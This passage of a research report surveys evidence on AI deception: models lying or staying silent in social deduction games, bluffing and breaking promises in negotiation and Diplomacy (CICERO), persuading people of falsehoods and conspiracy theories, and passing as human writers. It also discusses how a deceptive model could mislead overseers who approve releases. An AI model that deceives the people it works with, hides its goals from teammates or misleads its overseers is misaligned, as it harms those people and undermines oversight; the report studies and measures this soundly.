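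Each percentage comes from only 16 games, or 32 impostors, so the difference between 19% and 13% is two impostors. The two larger models are the only pair that differ by generation and not size. The experiment is too small to show how quickly detection declines from one generation to the next, but it does show that retraining the detector can partly reverse a decline with little effort. A developer who measures detectability should therefore try retraining before concluding that deception can no longer be detected.

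### Deception that nobody assigned

In the games so far, the rules required the impostors to deceive. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which deception is optional. Four AI agents choose between four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is a "death room". One agent knows which room that is, and in the basic version the others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents have 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 in which they can both talk and commit to a room.

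An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points. Two agents who share one get 1 point each, and three or more get nothing. An agent in the death room loses a point. If everyone avoids the death room, the four agents have only three food rooms, so at least two must share. This gives the informed agent a reason to let another agent walk into the death room, although it can be honest and still try to claim a food room for itself.

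Eight leading models of 2026 each played the informed agent 49 times. GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, behaved deceptively in 6% of its games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6 did so in every game. The average across the eight models was 73%, and the more capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic were no more honest than the cheaper ones.

These rates depend on a broad definition of deception. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it stays silent and lets another agent choose the death room. Silence may leave a false belief in place without causing one, so it doesn't always meet the definition used in this report. The difference in definitions matters most for Grok 4.6, which in 69% of its games either stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room. The two Claude models usually went further and proposed the death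 room to another agent, which implies that the room is safe. False statements were the main form of deception in only one of the 392 games.

The game measures propensity to deceive, because the informed agent can choose to be honest and nobody tells it to deceive. The deception is not quite unprompted, since the instructions tell the agents to maximise their scores and tell the informed agent that its knowledge is secret. A model might also take deception less seriously in a game than in real work.

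A high deception rate is not evidence of skill, because a model could reach 100% without ever having to tell a convincing lie. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of games, and this hardly varied with its behaviour. At least one of the other agents entered the death room in 94% of games. Uninformed agents have good reason to spread out, one to a room, which sends someone to the death room even if nobody deceives them.

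Ahn and colleagues found little connection between honesty and skill in their own game. They tested 12 models on MASK, which measures how often a model stays truthful under pressure to lie about something it knows. The more honest models won slightly less often as impostors, but the correlation (−0.16) was too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

### When the truth looks like a trick

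Honest warnings helped little in Four Bridges. When the informed agent named the death room, somebody entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% when it did not. Many agents questioned the warnings they received, including 84% of those played by Claude Opus 5. Agents who voiced doubts entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not. The doubts may not have caused the deaths, but the results suggest that suspicious agents are not necessarily good at detecting deception.

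Models can also be too trusting. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, tested how accusations from Werewolf games changed the beliefs of 40 open-weight models. Before reading the accusation, larger models were better at distinguishing wolves from villagers. But when a model already trusted the accuser, it became about equally suspicious of the accused whether the accuser was a villager or a wolf. A wolf that has earned trust can therefore turn the others against an innocent player.

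Models were honest much more often in Four Bridges when Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. The other agents also believed honest warnings more often, and an agent entered the death room in only one of the 229 games in which the informed agent was honest. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal had much less effect, and only Claude Opus 5 became substantially less deceptive.

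Casey and colleagues suspect that the agents became more honest because the others started asking who had the information. This fits the prediction that capable models will deceive less when they are more likely to be caught, although the models may simply have been answering a direct question. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived at high rates. Games in which the informed agent misled the others with a false statement rose from one to 42, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of them. In 39 of the 42, the agent denied having the information. When asked, most models were honest, but others told specific lies, which are easier to check than silence.

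## Deception in negotiation

Negotiation differs from Werewolf and Among Us, where only one side can win, because both negotiators want a deal, even though each wants the better part of it. Either can also walk away, so a negotiator who bluffs too far can lose the deal, and researchers can measure that loss in money or points.

Suppose a seller would accept any price above $40 and a buyer would pay up to $60. Researchers call the $20 between these limits the pie. A price of $50 splits it evenly. If the buyer falsely claims that she can't pay more than $45, and the seller believes her, she gets $15 of the pie instead of $10. But if he walks away, she gets nothing. If f is the chance that her bluff ruins the deal, bluffing pays on average only when

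(1 − f) × 15 > 10

which means that f must be below one in three. She might also do just as well by offering $45 and declining to explain.

Many people would accept her claim as ordinary haggling, but fewer would excuse her for agreeing to $50 and then paying $45. The seller may never learn that she lied about her limit, because he can't see her budget. He will notice if she breaks the agreement, though perhaps too late. When the buyer is a language model, its developer can detect a lie about the limit more easily than the seller can, because the true limit is usually written in the model's instructions.

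### An early negotiator that feigned interest

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had small neural networks negotiate with people recruited online over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, totaling 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made them too willing to compromise. The researchers then improved some of them in two ways. One was practice against a copy of the imitator, with points as the reward. The other was planning, in which a network drafted ten replies, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the best expected score.

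In one game, two hats were worth all 10 points to the network, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books and settled for the hats. The network scored 10 and the person 6. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this by comparing what the networks asked for with what the items were worth to them, and concluded that the networks had learned to deceive. That conclusion may go too far, because a network that asks for too much and then backs down would produce the same conversation. The network might also have gotten the same deal by asking only for the hats.

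The networks that bargained harder reached fewer deals with people.

| Network | Points per deal | Deals reached (%) | Average points, all games | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.2 | 76.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| With planning | 7.1 | 72.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| With practice and planning | 8.0 | 57.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The network in the last row outscored its partners but earned no more than the one in the first row, which gave in easily. Many people chose zero points over giving in. These figures reflect hard bargaining in general, and nobody measured how often the partners noticed that an interest was feigned.

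The same network had one misleading habit that people did notice. It would begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its partners. Lewis and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate such openings with the end of a negotiation.

### CICERO's promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's program CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022 and averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents. Meta described the program as "largely honest and helpful".

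Meta had some grounds for this description. CICERO planned moves for itself and for the player it was writing to, and its language model wrote messages to fit the plan. But it also discarded messages that it expected to hurt its own position, such as those that would reveal an attack to the victim. When it was time to move, it chose the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

where u(a) is how good the move looked for CICERO, and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a person would make that move after the same conversation. A promise therefore counted only because people tend to keep promises. Suppose that, after a certain promise, people keep it 90% of the time and attack 1% of the time. Keeping it then earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln(90), or about 0.014. If u runs from 0 for certain defeat to 1 for certain victory, CICERO would attack whenever it expected to improve its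 chances by more than about 1.4 percentage points. CICERO could send a message that matched its plan and break the promise a few minutes later.

Park and colleagues, who documented the betrayals described earlier, don't accept that CICERO merely changed its mind, because it had already planned to betray England when it made its promise. They also quote a lie that matching messages to planned moves could not have prevented, because the lie had nothing to do with moves. When a player asked CICERO where it had been during a ten-minute outage, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

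These examples show that CICERO deceived people, but not how often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the rate in 24 new games. Software extracted promised moves from the messages and flagged any promise that the sender did not carry out. It found 71% of broken promises, but only 51% of its flags were correct, so the rates are rough. It flagged 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other.

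Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive than CICERO. But CICERO sent about twice as many messages per game as a person. Per game, CICERO made about 1.3 flagged promises per player and people made about 1.4, so by that measure CICERO was about as unreliable an ally as a human player.

People marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, against 7.1% of messages from other people. They knew that a bot was playing, which may have made them suspicious. They were also poor at recognising each other's lies. People labelled their own lies as they sent them, so the researchers could check the recipients' guesses. People told each other 45 lies and caught five, or 11%, while wrongly marking about 7% of honest messages. Someone who marked messages at random at the same rate would have caught about three. There is no equivalent figure for CICERO's lies, because CICERO did not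 label its messages.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but deception doesn't seem to have been the reason. Its suggestions changed a person's planned move in 10.9% of attempts, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. The researchers ran another 180 games among copies of CICERO, in which only some copies could send messages. Starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The best form of communication added only 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result supports the view that CICERO won mainly through good tactics, although communication might matter more against people than against copies of CICERO.

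### Language models as bargainers

General-purpose language models can bargain without special training. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 against each other. In one game, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer valued the item at 60, as in the example above. GPT-4 was the best buyer and paid an average of 41, which gave it almost all the gains from the trade.

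Negotiating models can get favorable prices without lying. In 20% of its buying and selling games, GPT-3.5 treated selling for exactly 40 as its goal. The opening price also strongly influenced the final one, with a correlation of 0.72 in games between copies of GPT-4, so an extreme opening offer can work without any false claim. In one game, even a nonsensical proposal worked: GPT-3.5 kept proposing an impossible exchange, and GPT-4 corrected it twice but ended up offering it most of the money.

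Bianchi and colleagues then told GPT-4 to fake desperation and beg, which raised its payoff by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. They also told it to be cunning and insult its opponent. When the players had to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, this version won 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the instruction, because more of its negotiations ended without a deal.

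The researchers supplied both tactics, so the results are evidence of capability, not propensity. They didn't measure whether the other model noticed the act, although they could have looked for signs of suspicion in the private reasoning each model wrote before its messages.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) measured how often models lie in negotiations without being told to. Thirteen models negotiated over a job offer, a price for a service and a licence, for up to six rounds each. A language model that didn't know which models were negotiating judged whether they lied, and the researchers checked its judgments against those of people and other models. Lie rates varied widely between companies. The rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% for Grok-4. Grok-4 still bargained competitively, so a model evidently doesn't have to lie often to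 do well.

The same model could lie far more in one negotiation than in another. The lie rate of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, was 6.4% when there were several issues to settle and 46.8% when price was the only issue. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because most arguments about price rest on claims about costs, urgency or rival offers that the other side can't verify. Another possible reason is that haggling over a price leaves no room for a deal that benefits both sides, which makes honesty less useful.

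Liars gained a little. On average, a side that always lied to an opponent that never lied would get 3.2 percentage points more of the pie than if both sides lied equally often, or about $320 more of a $10,000 pie. The lies may not account for all of this gain, since models that bargain hard may also lie more.

The judges also rated each model's reputation from the transcripts. GPT-5.2 had one of the two highest scores despite how often it lied. Either its lies were hard to notice, or the judges regarded them as acceptable haggling. The scores don't measure how often the other negotiator noticed a lie. Lower reputation scores were associated with a larger share of the pie, but a negotiator that loses trust in one deal may do worse in the next, and the payoff from a single deal doesn't include that loss.

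Zhu and colleagues also had business students negotiate with GPT-5. When they negotiated only the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the value at stake. When the students negotiated a job offer with several terms, after coaching on that kind of problem, they took 53.8%, not significantly more than half. GPT-5 did better in the price-only negotiation, where models often lie more, but this doesn't show that lying gave it the advantage.

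### Hiding a goal from allies

A negotiator can also deceive by hiding what it wants. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Werewolf, where teammates normally share a goal. The researchers secretly told one player either to care only about its own survival or to work against its team. They tested four models from different companies, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal.

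The other players rarely noticed the deception. Twice a day, the researchers asked them whether anyone had a goal that didn't fit their role, not counting ordinary werewolves. The players answered "none" more than 90% of the time, even when there was such a player. The question may have been hard to answer in a game where werewolves already lie, but the deceivers' public remarks also looked much the same whatever their goal, even though their private reasoning clearly differed.

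In games with Qwen 3.5, the Doctor used its nightly protection on itself 5.7% of the time when it shared the team's goal, and 38% of the time when its only goal was to survive. Researchers can see these choices, but the other players cannot. In Diplomacy, everyone sees the moves, so players can compare them with earlier promises.

How much deceivers gained depended on their goal. Saboteurs did well, and in the worst case a disloyal Seer cut the villagers' win rate by 57 percentage points. Villagers who cared only about themselves also tended to hurt their team, by about 14 points on average. Although they escaped notice, they did not survive significantly more often, perhaps because keeping quiet also looks suspicious.

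### Are newer models more deceptive negotiators?

None of these studies was designed to track deception over successive model generations. Zhu and colleagues come closest, because they tested both Grok-3 and Grok-4 under the same rules. The lie rate fell from 16.1% for Grok-3 to 11.3% for Grok-4, while the share of correct calculations rose from 15.3% to 93.5%. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and another company's models might show the opposite, but this result is a reason not to assume that a better negotiator lies more often or more skillfully.

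The evidence that newer models bargain better is stronger. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues' most aggressive network failed to reach a deal in more than 40% of its negotiations with people recruited online. GPT-5 reached a deal in over 90% of its negotiations with trained students and did at least as well as they did. The games differed, so these figures don't measure the rate of progress, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

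No one knows whether newer models gain more from each lie. The estimate of 3.2 percentage points combines thirteen models of different ages, none from 2026. Researchers could find out by estimating each model's gain separately against the same opponents, and by asking those opponents after each deal which claims they had believed.

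## Persuasion experiments with human subjects

Persuasion trials, unlike any of the negotiation studies, record what people believed before and after they talked to a model. In a typical trial, a person rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats with an AI that argues for it, and rates it again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated, and the difference between the groups is the effect of the persuasion, in percentage points. These trials are the best direct measure of how much AI influences people.

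A model can persuade a voter without deceiving her, for example by giving her accurate figures about rents that change her mind about housing policy. It deceives her if it convinces her of something false, such as that the moon landings never happened, or if it changes her mind about housing with made-up figures, even though her new opinion is neither true nor false. It can also mislead her about its purpose, by posing as a neutral source when a campaign has told it what to argue. Most trials concern political opinions, so their headline results are about persuasion. The evidence on deception comes from the accuracy of the models' claims and from a few experiments in which researchers told a model to argue for a falsehood.

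### Newer models and larger models

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus et al., Anthropic, 2024) was an early comparison of model generations. Claude models and ordinary people wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on subjects such as the regulation of emotional AI companions. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument. Each generation of Claude shifted readers' ratings toward the claim more than the last, and the small remaining gap between Claude 3 Opus and the human writers could have been due to chance.

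The models' arguments were most persuasive overall when the prompt let them invent facts and sources. But when Anthropic had Claude 2 argue against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, readers hardly changed their minds. False arguments can persuade people who have no firm view without persuading people who know the answer.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of size much more precisely. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The effect rose with the logarithm of the computing power used to train a model:

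gain in percentage points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute / old compute)

Ten times the compute adds 1.59 points, so a hundred times adds about 3.2. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) had already suggested that larger models would make single written messages only slightly more persuasive.

Training methods and prompts mattered more than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues believed to be the same size, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, or by 27%. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%. With such training, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop matched the older version of GPT-4o. A developer who forecast persuasiveness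 from size alone would expect slow, steady progress and could fail to anticipate a large jump caused by a change in training between two releases.

The models' claims became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Overall, it was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

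It isn't clear that the falsehoods themselves persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This seems to contradict Anthropic's result, but it was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion, and false claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for that total. The models may have just made more mistakes as they tried to say more. If so, a developer looking for early attempts at deception would find what look like ordinary errors, even though those errors helped the model persuade people.

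### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 56 expert debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and earned bonuses for success. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters on how the AI had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

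The AI's advantage depended on how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more reliable.

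The most important result for detection is that people in the political conversations who heard many false claims were hardly more likely to feel deceived than people who heard none. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". The listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and nobody had asked them to look for lies, so this result covers only unprompted detection.

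### Arguing for the wrong answer

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, told the AI to mislead people on questions with a correct answer. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person whose pay depended on success. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI or might be unhelpful.

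| Persuader | Argued for | Followed the persuader (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 70.2 |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| Person | Right answer | 85.1 | 78.0 |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7 | 55.1 |
| Person | Wrong answer | 35.4 | 62.4 |

The figures for following a truthful persuader and for answering correctly should be closer, since they should describe the same choices. Both still show that Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether arguing for correct or incorrect answers.

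Claude's deceptive advice had a larger effect, in percentage points, than its truthful advice. People who answered alone were right 70.2% of the time. Truthful advice raised the share of right answers by 12.2 points, while deceptive advice raised the share of wrong answers by 15.1 points. People still followed true advice about twice as often as false advice, but much of that gap existed because they were already likely to be right without advice.

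Deceptive persuasion also had more people to work on, because 70.2 of every hundred people would have answered correctly without persuasion and only 29.8 would have answered wrongly. If Claude never drove anyone away from the answer it recommended, it corrected 12.2 of the 29.8, or 41%, and misled 15.1 of the 70.2, or 22%. The same calculation for human persuaders, who had money at stake, gives 26% and 11%. On this measure, both were clearly more successful at correcting people than at misleading them, but Claude misled people at about twice the rate that the human persuaders did.

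Claude's deception still failed on most of the people it could have misled, but many of them may have known the answer rather than detected the deception. The decline in Claude's influence during the quiz is better evidence of detection. Compliance with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points between the first question and the last, while compliance with its right answers showed no clear decline. Human persuaders' influence did not decline during the quiz.

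Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Their compliance with Claude then dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Naturally stubborn people could explain some of this drop, but they should have caused a similar one with human persuaders, where compliance barely changed. Most likely, people noticed that Claude was wrong and trusted it less afterwards. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar decline, although DeepSeek's false arguments still lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, while its true ones raised it by 8.3 points.

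### Talking people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared true and false persuasion on beliefs that people care about more than quiz answers. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale, and how often the chatbot's factual claims were false when it promoted the theory.

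| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o under orders to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6 |

On average, false persuasion worked about as well as true persuasion in the two experiments that let GPT-4o lie. But in the experiment without safeguards, large shifts toward the truth were more common, with 16% of participants moving at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory and 7% when it argued for it. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an older experiment with 1,192 people, found that an AI's deceptive explanations of whether something was true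 moved people more than its honest ones. These results and the quiz don't support the hope that people will reliably resist a false case because it is false.

The three newest models in the table promoted conspiracy theories more effectively than GPT-4o did. This is the closest these trials come to comparing false persuasion across model generations, and it suggests that newer models are better at it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the newer models were tested on different people, in an experiment that also asked participants to write social media posts.

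GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was told to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%, so participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The standard GPT-4o, from the same developer, had tried to promote the theory 97% of the time. The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 complied far less often than GPT-4o, but it provides little evidence of how well GPT-5.2 could deceive if it tried.

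Models that made more false claims were not always more persuasive. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Gemini had the smaller effect. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its effect, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points. The effect fell partly because GPT-4o ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. When it argued for the theory as instructed, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

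Participants in the first experiment rated the misleading chatbot as no more biased than the honest one, and their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) makes a stronger claim from a smaller experiment. Its participants found a chatbot that pushed immoral judgments as likeable and convincing as a neutral one, which the paper takes as a sign that they were unaware of the influence. That goes too far for a within-subject comparison of 53 people, because they could have noticed the influence and liked the chatbot anyway.

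### Whether it helps to know

Researchers have tested whether people resist persuasion better when they know who is speaking, what the speaker wants or which claims are false. The results differ a great deal.

Knowing that a message comes from an AI does little to reduce its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how much their opinions changed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier work, describes some experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But such ratings can differ from actual influence. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people rated a chatbot as less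 persuasive after learning how it worked on them, but their attitudes showed no corresponding change. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the lower ratings may also reflect fatigue or familiarity.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to GPT-5.6 Terra, which had instructions to argue for a policy and to hide that it was trying to persuade. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as an AI. People who also read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, including the order to conceal its goal, moved by only 6.3 points. The plain label probably failed to reduce the effect because at least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, knew that they had talked to an AI. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot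 providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but it does not require providers to disclose what the AI is trying to make users believe.

A general warning that an AI may try to persuade people can protect them about as well as a warning that also says which side it will argue for. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. This cut the change in attitudes by about 48%, an average reduction of only about two points on a 100-point scale. In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for, and this added no significant protection.

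Shoppers seem to benefit less from a warning. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards sponsored products. The researchers warned some participants that it would promote certain products, and labelled those products as sponsored. Even so, 55.5% of these participants chose a sponsored product, only slightly fewer than without the warning.

Awareness of an attempt therefore weakens persuasion without stopping it. People who read GPT-5.6 Terra's instructions still moved by 6.3 points, so an attempt can succeed even when people notice it. They weren't necessarily foolish, because somebody who knows that a lawyer is paid to argue one side may still find the evidence good. We also can't learn from these experiments how well warnings protect against falsehoods, because neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Orchinik and Rand tested false beliefs.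 A warning that makes people discount everything an AI says will also make them less likely to believe its true claims.

Correcting particular claims worked much better. After the chatbot without safeguards had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had another copy of the model rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Few people would get such a correction in ordinary life, since it came immediately after the deception and from a system that could go through the whole conversation. But the result shows that detection can defeat deception when the detector identifies the false claims and tells the victim in time.

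### From paid volunteers to overseers

The people in these trials differ from those who would oversee a powerful AI system, such as an engineer who decides whether to release a model after reading its account of its own test results. Participants were lay people who chatted for a few minutes about something that mattered little to them, and the quiz takers weren't allowed to search the web. An engineer would know the subject, could run further tests and would have a strong reason to do so. Claude 2's arguments against plain facts failed, which suggests that knowing the subject helps a good deal.

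The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But overseers don't have months to reconsider, so this fading does little to protect them. If an engineer approves a release because of a false report, her approval has already caused harm even if she stops believing the report the next day.

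Other differences favour the deceiver. Participants could compare what the AI said about housing or the moon landings with what they already knew, whereas an overseer may depend on the AI for information that nobody else has. She may also have found it reliable over months of work. In the quiz, Claude lost credibility partly because it argued for wrong answers about half the time. A model that lied only on one important question would give her no such warning, and none of these trials tested that strategy.

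Using several overseers should help, but how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If a false argument misleads one reviewer in five, and a release needs approval from three reviewers who judge independently, the argument will mislead all three less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If all three read the same persuasive report and lack the same information, the chance could be close to the original one in five. Persuasion trials measure how far individuals' views move, which isn't enough to work out how often a whole group would be misled.

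Persuasion experiments also provide little evidence about whether a model would deceive its overseers unprompted, because the researchers tell it what to argue. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people, separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour. Repeating both measurements on each new model would show whether the tactics become common before they become effective.

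So far, the trials show that current models can mislead many lay people who have no help, and that those people seldom notice. A model that failed in the same trials might still fool an expert who had to rely on its word. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write short messages slowly, and overseers could use this finding now. An overseer who insists on a few brief claims, and checks each one before accepting the next, removes the volume that made these models so persuasive.

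## How well people recognise AI-written text and AI conversation partners

In the persuasion trials, labelling the author as an AI made almost no difference to how far people's opinions moved. Researchers have separately tested whether human judges can recognise an AI without a label, over several generations of models. The results are the longest record we have of a deception that people once caught easily and later could not.

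Some researchers show people a passage and ask whether a person or a model wrote it. Others run a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In this test, a judge chats by text with a hidden partner, or with two at once, and decides who is human.

### Text from GPT-2 to GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave models of different sizes the titles and subtitles of news articles. The models wrote articles of about 200 words, and people judged whether a machine had written them. For comparison, the researchers included a small model deliberately made worse by adding randomness. Readers who gave a definite answer were correct about 86% of the time for that model, 55% for a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and 52% for the full 175-billion-parameter version.

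These models all belonged to one generation, so the decline shows the effect of model size rather than change over time. The 86% is also a poor starting point for a timeline because it comes from a model whose output was deliberately made worse, and nobody would release such a model.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) tested how well people could tell GPT-2 and GPT-3 text from human writing. Judges were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. In the GPT-3 test, judges guessed "human" two-thirds of the time, although the model wrote half of the texts. With accuracy at 50%, this implies that they caught about a third of GPT-3's passages and wrongly flagged about a third of the human ones. Three kinds of brief training raised accuracy to about 55% at best.

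How well people could recognise GPT-2's writing depends on the test. In *Show, Write, and Retrieve* (2021), crowd workers were right 73.6% of the time about articles from a version of GPT-2 given extra training on news, and 76.4% of the time about articles from Grover, another model that writes news. These workers may have been more careful than Clark's, or the articles may have contained more noticeable mistakes.

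### Cues that point the wrong way

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) tested whether people could recognise AI-written versions of the short self-descriptions that users post on websites. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the texts imitated profiles from the dating site OkCupid, the lodging site Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, accuracy was between 50% and 52%.

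The participants tended to agree with each other because they relied on the same cues. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, lists some of these cues. People took a text for human when it was more grammatical, had shorter words and used common word pairs more often. In fact, the human texts were less grammatical, had slightly longer words and used common pairs less often. Hancock worried that somebody could tune a model to fit these mistaken beliefs, so that it seemed more human than people do.

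Readers may already be unable to recognise AI poetry reliably. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites an experiment in which readers identified AI poems with 46.6% accuracy and rated them above human poems for rhythm and beauty.

In a 2021 experiment by Köbis and Mossink, participants had particular trouble recognising a model's texts when a person had picked out the best ones. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) recounts that explicit warnings that an AI might be the author didn't significantly improve accuracy, but did make people trust all the texts less, including honest human writing.

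### Text since GPT-3

Untrained readers have mostly scored at chance when judging text from later models. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news fragments written by people and by six language models. Their average scores for each model fell between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 was chance. Open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4o, so passing as a human writer no longer required a leading model.

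People who knew the subject were more accurate, and accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments. The second result needs some caution because participants made only about 2.2 judgments each on average (2,318 in total). Few can have made as many as 15, and those who did may have been unusually keen.

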